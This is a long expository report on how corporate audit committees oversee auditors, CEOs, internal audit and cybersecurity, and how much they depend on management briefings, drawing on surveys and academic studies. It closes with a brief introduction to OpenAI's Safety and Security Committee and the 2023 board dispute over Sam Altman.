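The evidence on reopening agreed figures is mixed. In *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, 67% of members said they discussed alternative accounting treatments. In surveys by KPMG, the share of British members who said they examined the main assumptions behind management's estimates "to a great extent" rose from 50% in 2010 to 75% in 2013. If members really do this, the parties who agreed the figures have to prepare for it. But the members were describing their own work, and the British and Malaysian surveys suggest that such descriptions are generous.

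Both readings may be right about different disputes. When management's accounting treatment plainly breaks a rule, everyone knows the committee would have to support the auditor, and the CFO will probably give way without a meeting. When the issue is a matter of judgement, nobody can be sure what the committee would do, and by going to the committee the auditor risks a good working relationship for an uncertain gain. The Malaysian survey found that most contentious issues are matters of judgement, so the committee probably has the least influence on the questions people argue about most. This is an inference from several partial studies, none of which observed a settlement as it happened.

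### What would separate the readings

Both readings predict few disputes at meetings, so the informative figures are each side's starting and final positions. Much of this information exists because audit firms record their work, including the errors they find.

A good test would follow companies where the committee changed but the CFO and audit partner stayed the same, such as when a former auditor replaces a retired banker as chair. If the CFO and partner take the committee's likely view into account when they settle, their agreed figures should move towards the auditor's opening position after the change, even if no more disputes reach a committee meeting than before. If they bypass the committee, the figures should stay about the same. Researchers would have to allow for auditors who expect to compromise and may therefore start with a higher number.

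They would also have to rule out other reasons for an auditor to be firm, such as the power to refuse a clean opinion, regulators' inspections and the risk of losing a good reputation. *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (2012) used data on errors from 2003 to 2006 and found that auditors were less likely to let managers leave material errors uncorrected when audit fees were higher, although a large fee might be expected to make an auditor more compliant. The researchers attribute this to auditors protecting their reputations, which they would have reason to do whether the committee was strong or weak. A settlement in the auditor's favour is therefore not enough to show that anyone feared the committee.

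Interviews could help if researchers asked about particular cases. An audit partner could describe the last time the firm gave up part of a proposed correction, and what would have happened if it had refused. The CFO could answer the same questions about that dispute, and the committee chair could say when they heard about it and whether they were told the opening figures.

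## Who really chooses the auditor, and what a powerful chief executive changes

The audit committee has the legal power to hire the external auditor, yet auditors have repeatedly told researchers that executives have more influence over the choice. A company's search for a new auditor is a good way to check this, because the competing firms have to decide whom to impress.

### One company's search

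Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013), in *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?*, followed one company's search for an auditor as it happened. The search began when the partner in charge of the company's audit was due to rotate off. An audit firm can normally supply another partner, but this company issued a request for proposal, inviting firms to bid, and ended up changing firms. Recent legislation had given its audit committee the power to choose the auditor.

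The committee delegated the appointment decision to management, which already had significant control over the selection. The bidders behaved as if they expected this. They tried to stand out from their rivals by repeatedly showing that they were responsive and committed to management rather than to the committee.

The bidders' behaviour is better evidence than an auditor's opinion in an interview, because they could have lost a large contract by courting the wrong people. The evidence comes from only one company, and its managers may have picked the best firm. But a committee that lets managers decide gives up its clearest power over the auditor, even if they choose well.

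Management can also shape the choice when the committee keeps the final vote, and its influence can start before a tender. The British Competition Commission's *Summary of calls held with Company N* describes an unnamed asset manager where all the managers who had dealt with the incumbent auditor assessed it each year, along with the audit committee and the company's chairman. This is a sensible way to collect information, but the auditor had checked the work of most of the people assessing it.

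In Tapestry Networks' *The audit tender process* (2024), members of European audit committees say the committee has authority over the tender. It recommends a tender to the full board, then has management draft the request for proposal and its criteria. The members compare firms on factors including their technology, the quality of the proposed team and the fee.

The weight given to each criterion can decide the winner. Suppose two hypothetical firms receive these scores out of ten:

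| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 9 | 7 |
| Responsiveness to management | 6 | 9 |
| Value for money | 7 | 8 |

If rigour counts for 60% and the other two criteria for 20% each, Firm A wins:

- Firm A: 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.0
- Firm B: 0.6 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.6

If management drafts the criteria and weights rigour at 30%, responsiveness at 40% and value at 30%, Firm B wins by 8.1 to 7.2. The committee could study the scores carefully and vote for the higher-scoring firm in both cases. It would control the outcome only if it had set the weights itself or had asked how the result changed under different weights.

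Committee members may also want a responsive auditor themselves. In the choice experiment by Doxey and colleagues, the accuracy of a firm's past opinions explained more of members' choices than any other measure of audit quality. How well the auditor "communicates with management and the committee" mattered about as much, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Because that description combines two kinds of communication, a member who wants an auditor to bring bad news to the committee promptly and a member who wants one who gets along with the CFO would prefer the same hypothetical firm. So a committee can freely choose the auditor that management also wanted, and an observer can't tell from the appointment alone who influenced whom.

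### Executives who hire a firm they know

In *Management Influence on Auditor Selection and Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence*, Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Lennox and Mauler (2015) looked for management's influence by studying ties between executives and audit firms at many companies, such as an executive having once worked for the firm. If committees chose auditors without regard to management's preferences, such ties should make little difference. Suppose four equally suitable firms, including the executive's former firm, compete for each of 100 audits. The former firms should win about 25, so if they won 35, the extra ten would suggest that someone had favoured them.

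Dhaliwal and colleagues found that companies remained more likely to hire audit firms with ties to their executives after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But they found no consistent evidence that auditor independence suffered.

The second finding matters as much as the first because Congress moved the appointment to the committee out of fear that auditors would give way to the executives who hired them. If executives still influence the choice but auditors stand firm, the Act has failed to change who chooses but may still have avoided the harm Congress feared. An executive who used to work at an audit firm may simply know which of its partners are good. The firm also has its own reputation to protect, no matter who chose it.

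However, a loss of independence is hard to detect, because most companies have nothing serious to hide and a compliant auditor would usually sign the same accounts as a tough one. Suppose that 5% of companies publish accounts with a material error and that a tie raises this to 6%. Among 500 companies with ties, that means 30 errors instead of 25. Chance commonly moves such a count by about five in either direction, so a study of that size could easily miss a one-fifth increase.

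Audit firms can also create ties themselves. The accounting firm EY runs an entrepreneur award, which an average of 0.7% of public companies won each year between 1986 and 2022. Kmieciak (2023) expected the goodwill from the award to make winners more likely to hire EY as their auditor, but was unsure how it would affect the match between auditor and client. Goodwill might help the two work together, or it might weaken the auditor's independence and keep better-suited audit firms from competing.

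Ties formed through other boards do look harmful. Some chief executives and CFOs are also outside directors of another company, where they get to know its auditor. Companies that switched to an auditor their executive knew in this way had more misstatements afterwards than other companies that changed auditors. The effect was stronger when the same office of the audit firm audited both companies. A current relationship with particular people may be more dangerous than having once worked for a firm with thousands of employees.

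*Auditor Hiring Control* presents further data suggesting that management remains involved in hiring auditors, and treats the effect on companies' reporting as an open question. It varies who controls the hiring in separate experiments with experienced auditors and with people who prepare accounts. This avoids a basic problem with company data, which is that companies where management controls the hiring probably differ in many other ways too.

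### Choosing the people who will question you

A chief executive who has a say in picking committee members may not need to influence the choice of auditor. This was easier to observe before 2002, because some audit committees still included managers or people who did business with the company.

Klein (1998), in *Economic Determinants of Audit Committee Composition and Activity*, treated a chief executive as influential if he or she sat on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, or if the company had no such committee. Klein also measured power by how many years the chief executive had been on the board. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to have insiders and directors with business ties on their audit committees, and those committees tended to meet less often.

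Klein also tested whether audit committees differ because some companies need closer monitoring than others. A large company, or one with heavy debts or a high risk of lawsuits, may need more than a small and steady one. Committees seemed to vary with these needs, so some of the differences between them were reasonable, but the chief executive's influence also mattered.

In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack used the same sign of involvement to study appointments to the whole board. Companies where the chief executive was involved appointed fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. Their new independent directors were more likely to serve on many other boards. Share prices also reacted less favourably to these independent appointments, apparently because investors expected less from a director whom the chief executive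 had helped to choose.

Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011), in *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, tested whether the benefit of an independent and expert audit committee depends on how the company chooses its directors. They looked at restatements, which are corrections to accounts that a company has already published. Frequent restatements suggest that nobody checked the originals well enough. Companies with independent and expert committees generally restate less, but this benefit was much smaller where the chief executive had a formal part in selecting directors.

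Since 2002, audit committee members have had to be independent, and regulations keep chief executives out of the formal nomination process. Researchers have therefore turned to studying differences among directors who all count as independent.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. As the co-opted share of the board rose, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance, and the chief executive's pay rose without becoming more closely linked to performance. The quality of monitoring was better explained by the share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive than by the usual count of independent directors.

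Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees*, applied the measure to audit committees. If three of a committee's four members joined the board after the current chief executive's appointment, its co-option is 75%. The researchers tested for a direct link between co-option and the quality of accounts, rather than an interaction, and found that accounts got worse on both measures of quality as co-option rose.

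The first measure was misstatements, and the second was the size of discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. Researchers estimate the normal level for that kind of company and treat the rest as discretionary. If a company reports $30 million of accruals and the estimate is $22 million, the other $8 million may reflect managers' choices or an unusual year, so the misstatements are the stronger evidence.

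Co-option is an imperfect sign of loyalty, however. The members of WorldCom's audit committee came from companies it had acquired while Bernard Ebbers was chief executive, so they would count as co-opted, although they owed their seats partly to their old companies. The measure also rises almost automatically with time. If one seat on a four-member committee changes hands every two years, co-option goes from zero to 100% in eight years, even if the chief executive never suggests a candidate. High co-option may therefore partly reflect a chief executive's growing confidence or a company's long-standing habits.

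Direct evidence of friendship avoids some of these problems. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) reported on research that distinguished chief executives' friends from people they knew through professional advice. When committee members were friends of the chief executive, auditors put in less effort and were less likely to warn that a distressed company might fail. They were also less likely to report serious control weaknesses, and more likely to report them late. The researchers suggested that friends may be "less critical of the CEO's financial reporting policies". In the survey by Wilbanks and colleagues, members with personal ties to the chief executive also reported doing less about the risk of fraud.

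Bedford (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, found that companies with powerful chief executives had fewer effective accounting experts on their audit committees and were less likely to appoint one as chair. Without such experts, powerful chief executives were more likely to use their discretion over the accounts to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts.

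Bedford found no evidence that the experts were turning these companies down, although careful directors have good reason to avoid a weak committee. The companies' own choices are therefore the more likely explanation. The results suggested informal influence, including the chief executive's social ties with members of the nominating committee. Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues also list significant involvement by the chief executive among the obstacles governance committees face when they try to make boards more effective.

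Even an honest chief executive may prefer directors who are pleasant to work with and understand the business, and may sincerely regard a persistent questioner as a poor fit. Giving the chief executive a say in choosing directors has some advantages, since a director who can't work with management will have trouble getting information from it. But the qualities that make directors agreeable can also make them less useful as overseers.

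### When an expert helps, and when one does not

Keeping chief executives out of the selection may still not be enough, because power can also affect what members achieve once they have joined.

In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) tested whether the benefit of financial expertise on the audit committee changed with the chief executive's power, which statisticians call an interaction. They measured power with an index of ten characteristics of each chief executive, and treated weaknesses in a company's internal controls as evidence of poor monitoring. Every committee in the sample was fully independent, so differences in formal independence could not affect the results.

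When the chief executive had little power, companies with more financial expertise on the audit committee had fewer control weaknesses. This link weakened steadily as the chief executive's power increased and disappeared above a certain level.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let P be the chief executive's power on a scale from 0 to 10, and let E be 1 if the committee has a financial expert and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the number of companies with a control weakness, out of every 100, is:

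12 + 0.25 × P − 8 × E + E × P

The last term is the interaction, which makes the expert's effect depend on the chief executive's power, P. Adding an expert changes the number of weaknesses per 100 companies by −8 + P, so an expert prevents eight weaknesses when P is zero and one fewer for each extra point of power.

| Chief executive's power | Weaknesses per 100 companies, no expert | Weaknesses per 100 companies, with expert | Difference |
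|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 8 fewer |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 4 fewer |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | None |

In the table, an expert prevents two-thirds of the weaknesses under the least powerful chief executives and none under the most powerful. If the three groups were equally large, a study that ignored power would find nine weaknesses per 100 companies with an expert and 13 per 100 without one. The study could correctly report that experts help on average and still falsely reassure investors about the companies with the most powerful chief executives.

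An expert who doubts a figure needs the documents behind it, staff who will speak frankly and colleagues who will support a delay. A dominant chief executive could make all of these harder to get, so the expert may get a much less useful answer than an expert at another company who asks the same question.

Lisic and colleagues found that power did more to weaken the committee where chief executives made larger gains from trading in their own company's shares. Agency theory would predict this, because those chief executives have more to gain from a weak committee. They also found that chief executives' involvement in selecting directors did not drive their results. This suggests that power can weaken a committee even when the chief executive had no part in choosing it, whereas Carcello, Neal and colleagues point to the chief executive's role in that choice. Both could be true, and a chief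 executive with both kinds of influence would be especially hard to oversee.

### Selection and weak measures

None of these studies assigned chief executives or directors to companies at random, so some of the differences may have existed before the directors arrived.

Bedford's finding that powerful chief executives have fewer effective experts shows how a simple comparison could mislead. Suppose there are 100 companies at each level of power in the table, and that 80 have an expert at the lowest level, 50 at the middle and 20 at the highest. A simple comparison would show about seven weaknesses per 100 companies with an expert and 13.4 per 100 without, a difference of 6.4. But the average benefit across the three levels is four fewer weaknesses per 100 companies. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because most of the experts are at companies with weak chief executives, where controls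 are better anyway.

Researchers can allow for this by comparing companies with similar chief executives, but only as far as they can measure power, and they don't fully agree on how to do that. Klein considered counting chief executives who also chaired the board as more powerful, but dropped the idea because earlier studies and the data showed no link between holding both roles and dominance. Another team at the time included holding both roles in its definition of power and got a contradictory result. An index of ten characteristics depends less on any one doubtful choice, but two chief executives can get the same score for quite different reasons.

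Causation can also run the other way. A company that discovers bad accounting may fire its chief executive, which resets co-option to zero, and then improve its controls and accounts under pressure from regulators. The data would then show better accounts alongside low co-option, even if nobody on the old committee had been loyal to the old chief executive.

Control weaknesses are a particularly awkward measure because researchers count only the ones that companies report. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies with powerful chief executives and no expert have a real weakness, and half of them report it. Among another 100 such companies that do have an expert, only 14 have a weakness, but ten report it. Real weaknesses are almost a third lower with an expert, yet both groups report ten. Part of what Lisic and colleagues found under powerful chief executives could therefore reflect experts exposing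 hidden problems. This concern has some empirical support, since the research on friendship ties found that auditors reported fewer weaknesses where committee members were the chief executive's friends.

Some measures of a good audit are even weaker. *Board co-option and audit quality* uses 9,605 observations, each covering one American company in one year, and finds lower audit quality where more directors are co-opted. The paper measures quality by whether a company hires one of the four largest audit firms and how much it pays for the audit. High fees can pay for more work, but they can also reflect a complicated or risky business. Enron would have scored well on both measures, because it paid very large fees to Andersen, then one of the five largest firms.

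Expertise is no easier to measure. Szerwo (2017), in *Audit Committee Expertise*, asked whether accounting experts on American committees after the Act monitored financial reporting better than other financial experts. The experiment on audit adjustments gives some reason to expect that they would, but it used an invented case, so it can't show what an accountant achieves where the chief executive controls the information. Bedford's distinction between effective experts and the rest also suggests that the label "expert" alone is a poor guide to effectiveness.

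Changes in the law offer a better test because companies did not choose them. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* compares companies that had to change their boards or audit committees to meet new requirements with companies that already complied. If fraud rates in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference in how they changed shows the effect of the reform. Requiring more independent directors on the whole board significantly reduced fraud, while requiring a completely independent audit committee had a weaker effect.

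The comparison isn't perfect, because companies that had resisted independent directors may also have been the most frightened by the scandals. Still, the result fits the evidence on powerful chief executives. An audit committee can question the accounts and replace the auditor, but only the full board can replace the chief executive.

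## How members prepare, question and depend on briefings

An audit committee member who doubts a figure usually starts with a paper that the CFO's staff wrote. The member can ask for more information, but has to know what is missing, and most of what members know about the company comes from earlier papers by the same people. How well members can question a figure therefore depends heavily on who drafts and edits the papers, when they arrive, and how much time the meeting leaves for questions.

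### From the finance department to the committee table

Management normally writes the first draft of the agenda. In Tapestry Networks' *Audit Committee Realities* (2020), 55 audit committee chairs at large European companies said they take responsibility for the agenda, though some of them revise management's draft. An American chair told Tapestry Networks about setting the agenda with the CFO and the chief accounting officer.

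The chair often acts as an editor too. Some of the European chairs call every presenter beforehand to focus the discussion and prepare for controversial issues. The American chair spends an hour with the head of internal audit before each meeting and goes through the presentation "line by line". An attentive chair can make a presenter rewrite a vague paragraph. But the other members see only the final version, and the changes may have removed something odd that one of them would have asked about.

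Published figures on the length of briefing papers are hard to find, but complaints about it are common. The volume of material was the most frequent complaint among the 27 directors two academics interviewed for the Center for Audit Quality's *Voices from the Audit Committee* (2026). In Tapestry Networks' *Staying ahead of the curve* (2026), a chair faced with "massive decks" of slides now insists on summaries of no more than two pages, starting with the CFO's. One European chair said appendices had become "dumping grounds", and another banned them and found that meetings became much shorter.

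Members are more likely to read a short paper, and a long one can hide a problem almost as effectively as omitting it. But whoever writes the two-page summary decides which facts most members will see. Enron's committee reviewed eight of the CFO's deals from a single page. A summary is much safer if members can still get the full document and sometimes compare the two.

Papers that arrive late are harder to test. One chair in Tapestry Networks' 2025 discussions had joined a board where documents arrived during the meeting, and pushed until the committee got its papers three days ahead. Another committee refuses to hear any item whose papers arrive less than 48 hours before the meeting. The 27 directors in Morrison's *Directors Speak* (2026) often wanted papers about a week ahead.

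If the papers run to 300 pages and a member needs two minutes per page, reading them takes ten hours, which is hard to fit into 48 hours alongside another job. Receiving them a week ahead also gives members time to send questions while management can still revise the papers. The European chairs valued early delivery for this reason.

### Two and a half hours, much of it presentation

Quarterly audit committee meetings last 2 hours and 28 minutes on average, according to Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2025), a survey of 237 people, most of whom serve on the boards of American listed companies. The average was 2 hours and 44 minutes the year before, though the fall may only reflect a different mix of respondents. Four meetings total just under ten hours a year, and some committees hold extra ones. The European chairs reported about six meetings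 a year of roughly three and a half hours each, or 21 hours a year.

Audit committee agendas have grown. One member told Tapestry Networks, "We've added more topics without adding time." Cunningham, Stein and colleagues interviewed 29 American members for *Redefining Perceived Boundaries*, and some had reluctantly taken on new subjects because the board gave them to the audit committee by default.

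A 148-minute meeting with twelve items allows about 12 minutes for each. WorldCom's committee had the same amount of time for each of its five duties in an hour. If a presenter talks for two-thirds of that time, four minutes are left for questions. Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality suggest using one-third for prepared remarks, which would leave eight minutes.

Many audit committees apparently still lack good briefings and enough time to discuss them. In the 2025 survey, 40% of respondents said better presentations would make their meetings more effective, 34% wanted more discussion or engagement from members, and 29% wanted better pre-reads. Corporate Board Member's *Four Strategies To Enhance The Effectiveness Of Your Audit Committee Meetings* reports that 22 of the 27 directors interviewed said presentations often leave little room for discussion. In the 2026 survey, Deloitte's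 *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, the most popular improvement was better discussion and challenge, chosen by 41%. Members made a similar complaint to KPMG in 2008 and 2009.

Yet 88% of the respondents in 2025 agreed that they had enough time to cover the agenda. Both answers can be sincere, because a committee can cover every item on its agenda and still have no time for a subject that nobody put there. Having enough time for the agenda is therefore weak evidence that it included the right subjects.

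Only 18% of respondents thought members should prepare better, but this may understate the problem because respondents were partly judging themselves. Presenters have a reason to recite their slides if they suspect some members haven't read them. One chair warned that a committee should leave routine items for members to read on their own only if they can be trusted to do so.

### What chairs do about it

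Chairs know far more than other members about what is coming up at meetings. The European chairs estimated that they spent over 85 hours a year on committee business outside meetings, about four times as long as in meetings. How a chair uses those hours partly determines what the rest of the committee learns.

For *How Audit Committee Chairs Address Information-Processing Barriers*, Free, Trotman and Trotman (2021) interviewed 24 experienced chairs at leading Australian listed companies. They treated the committee as a group that has to gather, share and work through information, and asked what gets in the way. For example, an industry specialist may notice a strange sales figure but say nothing because the accountants seem satisfied. The researchers identified six ways in which chairs deal with such barriers, including choosing members, holding meetings beforehand, handling disagreements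 between management and the auditor, and running the formal meeting.

The chairs who spoke to Tapestry Networks wanted members with different backgrounds because people who have had the same career tend to ask the same questions. One chair asked a talkative member not to always speak first. Others said that members drift towards the chair's opinion once they hear it, and that a chair can avoid this by asking for everyone else's view first.

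These tactics help a committee make better use of the information it has, but they do much less to get it information it hasn't received. One committee goes further by keeping a list of people in the company it wants to meet, and its chair invites two of them to each meeting. Because the members decide who is on the list, management has less control over whom they hear from.

Calls before the meeting can strengthen or weaken oversight, as the field studies of informal influence found. One chair asks the CFO and the auditor to raise any problem well in advance, because in the meeting "it's too late". Chairs also told the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, that frequent contact with the auditor builds trust and avoids surprises in formal meetings (*2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs*, 2026). Early warning gives the chair time to investigate, but the CFO and the auditor can also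 use that time to settle on one answer.

Free and colleagues rely on chairs' descriptions of their own methods, so their evidence is stronger on what experienced chairs try than on what works.

### Three ways to read the same paper

Members who receive the same papers may look for different things in them. Couchoux (2024), in *Navigating knowledge and ignorance in the boardroom*, found three styles of oversight, which differed in how members prepared, how much time they spent on it and what they asked. According to the Sprott School of Business's account of the research, which has the same title, she interviewed 21 Canadian members between May 2018 and June 2019, 14 of whom were CPAs.

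Observing members stay out of accounting questions and think more about the company's plans and how it uses its resources. Inspecting members spend a lot of time checking that financial disclosures are accurate and follow the rules. Storytelling members want shareholders to find the reports easy to understand. Members can mix styles, but they tend to favour the one that fits their earlier career.

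An invented example shows what each style might miss. A company's accounts value a chain of clinics that it bought at $420 million. Management expects the clinics to bring in $36 million of cash every year, and works out what they are worth by dividing that sum by the yearly return that investors would want for the risk:

- At a return of 9%, which management used last year, the clinics are worth $36 million ÷ 0.09 = $400 million, so the company must write off $20 million.
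- At 8%, which management uses this year, they are worth $36 million ÷ 0.08 = $450 million, so it writes off nothing.

An observing member asks whether the company should open more clinics, and may not notice that the rate has changed. An inspecting member probably notices, asks why and checks the note in the accounts against the rules. But if a large health insurer is about to stop sending patients to the clinics, the $36 million is too high, and checking the paper won't reveal this if the paper doesn't mention the insurer. The observing member, who follows the business, is more likely to have heard about the insurer. A storytelling member makes the note clearer to shareholders but doesn't correct the wrong figure.

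These blind spots are inferences from what each kind of member pays attention to. Couchoux studied how members understood their role and did not test which errors they caught. The blind spots suggest that a committee needs a mix of styles, but a mix helps only if members listen to each other. Chairs told Tapestry Networks that discussions easily slip into "let the expert ask the questions".

Couchoux concluded that committees have both substantive and symbolic roles. If members differ as much as her interviews suggest, a company can replace one diligent director with another and lose a line of questioning without anyone noticing.

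### The controls that get the least time

Audit committees also divide their attention unevenly across a company's internal controls. In *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting*, the survey by Weickgenannt, Hermanson and Sharma, members reported spending the most time on monitoring activities and the control environment, and the least on revenue controls and information and communication. Monitoring activities, such as internal audits, check whether controls still work. The control environment includes ethics and the attitude of senior managers.

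A control over revenue might be a rule that nobody records a sale until the goods have left the warehouse. Auditors test such controls in detail, so committees can reasonably leave much of this to them. The low score for information and communication is more worrying, because this part of internal control covers how a company produces reliable information and gets it to the people who need it, including the committee. If the system is poor, the briefings will be poor too, and members who rarely examine the system may have no other way of finding out.

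The researchers also found that committees did more to oversee controls at larger companies and in regulated industries, and where the responding member was older or had worked in internal audit. Surprisingly, they did less where the member was a CPA. This contrasts with the experiment on audit adjustments, in which only the CPAs became more supportive of the auditor after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. CPAs may trust the auditors' tests and see less need to repeat the work. They may also define oversight more strictly and so rate their own committees lower. The researchers described this part of their analysis as exploratory, so it's a weak reason to avoid appointing accountants.

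### What internal audit brings to the board, and what it leaves out

Internal audit is the committee's best chance of hearing from inside the company about matters senior managers would rather not discuss. For *The Evaluation of Corporate Governance*, Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues (2023) interviewed 29 heads of internal audit at American listed companies, who each also reported to a senior manager such as the chief executive, the CFO or the general counsel.

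The researchers asked 25 of them how they raise a problem, and all 25 said they generally take it to management before the committee. One interviewee said that going straight to the committee would make you "just a tattletale". Five described exceptions, such as suspected fraud by senior executives. Going to management first makes sense because managers can correct a mistaken finding, start work on a solution and keep trivial matters off a crowded agenda.

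But management also gets a chance to change the message. Executives asked some interviewees to soften the wording, spread bad news over several meetings, or say nothing because a solution was only months away. One interviewee raised an issue with management and lost their job before the first opportunity to tell the committee. The same interviewee described learning the night before a board meeting that an issue was missing from the papers, and leaving an envelope with the details at the committee chair's seat.

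Private sessions did not remove the pressure. One head of internal audit found the five-minute private session the hardest part of the meeting: "What do I say, what do I not say?" Criticising the chief executive was especially difficult, and the same interviewee compared it to pressing a nuclear button. Several interviewees preferred to telephone the chair or meet over a meal.

Another sometimes asked the chair to raise a question in the meeting, since the other executives "can't fault me for answering a question". The exchange would be one of the more substantive moments of the meeting because it brought out something that management had not offered, though an observer who knew the question was planted might see it as ceremonial.

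Cunningham and colleagues mainly asked whether anyone checks how well a company governs itself, including how its board and top executives behave, and found mostly partial checks. Of the 28 interviewees who described their current practice, 24 mentioned parts of the yearly audit plan, such as comparing committees' minutes with their charters or counting employees who had completed mandatory training. Twenty mentioned the board's evaluations of itself, but boards often did not share these, and one head of internal audit had never seen the results or asked for them.

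The interviewees knew how to review a company more thoroughly than they reviewed their own. When asked how they would review another company with unlimited time and resources, they described a thorough process that began with the board and worked down, and most said they would interview directors and executives. None listed such interviews as something they did at their own companies. They said they lacked time, money and an agreed standard, and nearly half doubted that the board and management would support a review.

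The researchers concluded that most of these companies had a kind of decoupling called symbolic implementation, in which people do real work that has little connection to the policy's purpose. In the simpler kind, symbolic adoption, a company announces a policy and does little about it. For example, under symbolic implementation an auditor may correctly confirm that 97% of employees have finished their ethics training, but the committee still doesn't know whether the chief executive bullies the finance staff.

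The sample probably makes internal audit look bolder than it is. Many interviewees volunteered through their professional institute, and others came through the researchers' own contacts. People who have given in to a powerful executive are less likely to volunteer for an interview about it. The interviews show that even confident auditors with direct access to the committee think carefully about what to tell it, but they don't show how often executives interfere.

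### Learning cybersecurity from the people who run it

Members who know accounting can spot a weak answer about it, but they may find this harder with cybersecurity. In the 2025 survey, 62% of respondents said that the audit committee had the main responsibility for overseeing cybersecurity, and half ranked cybersecurity among the three skills that would most improve their committee. The audit partners interviewed in the 2020s said that committees often rely on them for education on the subject.

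In *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) examined what happens on boards that lack cybersecurity expertise. Of 1,000 randomly chosen American companies, fewer than 15% disclosed a director with this expertise, while all disclosed a financial expert. The researchers also interviewed 20 directors, five of whom were cybersecurity experts, and 18 executives and consultants who advise boards on security.

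Directors without expertise took cybersecurity very seriously, and some were anxious about it. They followed the recommended practices, such as setting aside meeting time for a report from the chief information security officer and asking questions about it. But the experts said the questions were often superficial, such as "How are we doing?", or prompted by the news, such as "Could that happen to us?" The researchers concluded that this oversight was mostly symbolic, even when these directors did the same things as expert directors.

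The wording of a question makes a large difference to how much directors learn from the answer. A security officer can answer "How are we doing?" with a reassuring chart. If a director asks when the company last restored its payroll system from a backup and how long that took, the officer has to give a date and a number of hours, or admit that nobody has tried. But a director needs some knowledge to think of that question, and more to judge whether the restoration was fast enough.

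Some boards relied on the security officer to teach them the concepts, the risks, the aims of the security programme and even how to oversee it. That officer then largely decides what the report covers and which measurements count as success. Even if the officer is honest and chooses well, the board has no independent way to check those choices.

The directors without expertise were also less likely to see slanted reports as a problem. The experts and the security officers both saw filtering as a serious problem. The experts' opinion calls for some caution, because directors and consultants who know about cybersecurity benefit if boards want more people like them. The officers' opinion is stronger evidence, because they write the reports and would have an easier time if nobody suspected them of filtering.

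Most boards are unlikely to gain cybersecurity expertise soon by recruiting. Interviewees said few qualified candidates were available, and directors without the expertise generally thought their business experience was enough. The SEC proposed making companies disclose which directors had it, but left that requirement out of its final rule in 2023.

Auditors can fill some of the gap, and committees already use them to teach other subjects. One of the European chairs had the external auditor develop a programme to teach new members how the company makes and sells its products and how the accounting follows from that. This is efficient because the auditor knows the company well, but it also means that the committee learns what a good audit looks like from the firm whose audit it has to judge.

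The same problem is now appearing with artificial intelligence. In the 2026 survey, 82% of respondents described their oversight of their companies' AI governance as emerging or limited, and 70% said that technology, including AI, was the skill their committee most needed. In Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI*, 57% of audit partners named AI governance as one of the biggest challenges for audit committees, and 51% named cybersecurity.

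### When reliance becomes ratification

Audit committees have little choice but to depend on management, because a few outsiders who meet for ten or twenty hours a year can't gather their own facts about a company with thousands of employees. FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* describes a review that identified ten barriers to effective board monitoring from almost 300 research articles. The reviewers had first published it under a title that called effective monitoring implausible. If the reviewers are right, a committee that tried to verify everything would fail and neglect its other work.

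The law accepts that directors depend on information from others, and few sensible people would agree to serve if it didn't. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

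Trust also has practical benefits. A chair told Tapestry Networks that regulators seem to want the chair and the CFO to be "the greatest enemies", but argued that an effective committee needs the two to trust each other enough for their relationship to survive a confrontation. A CFO who expects hostility will probably volunteer less information. Another chair did not need to know everything, but wanted to hear early about what mattered.

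The difficulty with relying on briefings is that the CFO decides what matters. Members can reasonably rely on management to collect the facts and suggest which are important. But if nothing in the committee's procedure could reveal that management got this wrong, members are only ratifying management's judgment. They can do so without breaking the law, because good faith protects a director who trusted the wrong person for understandable reasons.

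Suppose the general counsel tells a committee that the company will probably win a lawsuit, so the accounts don't need to include the possible loss. One committee asks whether the general counsel is comfortable with this and moves on. Another asks what the outside lawyers wrote, whether anyone disagreed, and how similar cases ended. Both committees rely on lawyers and will probably approve the accounts, but only the second would find out if the outside lawyers had put the chance of losing at 60%.

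By this standard, committees are in the best position on financial reporting, where the external auditor gives them a second account and most have a member who can follow it. This account is less useful when the audit firm and the CFO have already agreed on what to say. Internal audit reports fall in between, since much depends on whether the chair hears the original finding or the version that management asked for. Committees are in the weakest position on cybersecurity at companies where the security officer writes the report, picks the measurements and has taught the directors how to read them.

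## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) works much like an audit committee but reviews AI models instead of accounts. Even before the SSC existed, some of OpenAI's directors had concluded that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them.

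In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired chief executive Sam Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the board's public explanation that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman returned within days, after staff protested, and two independent directors resigned.

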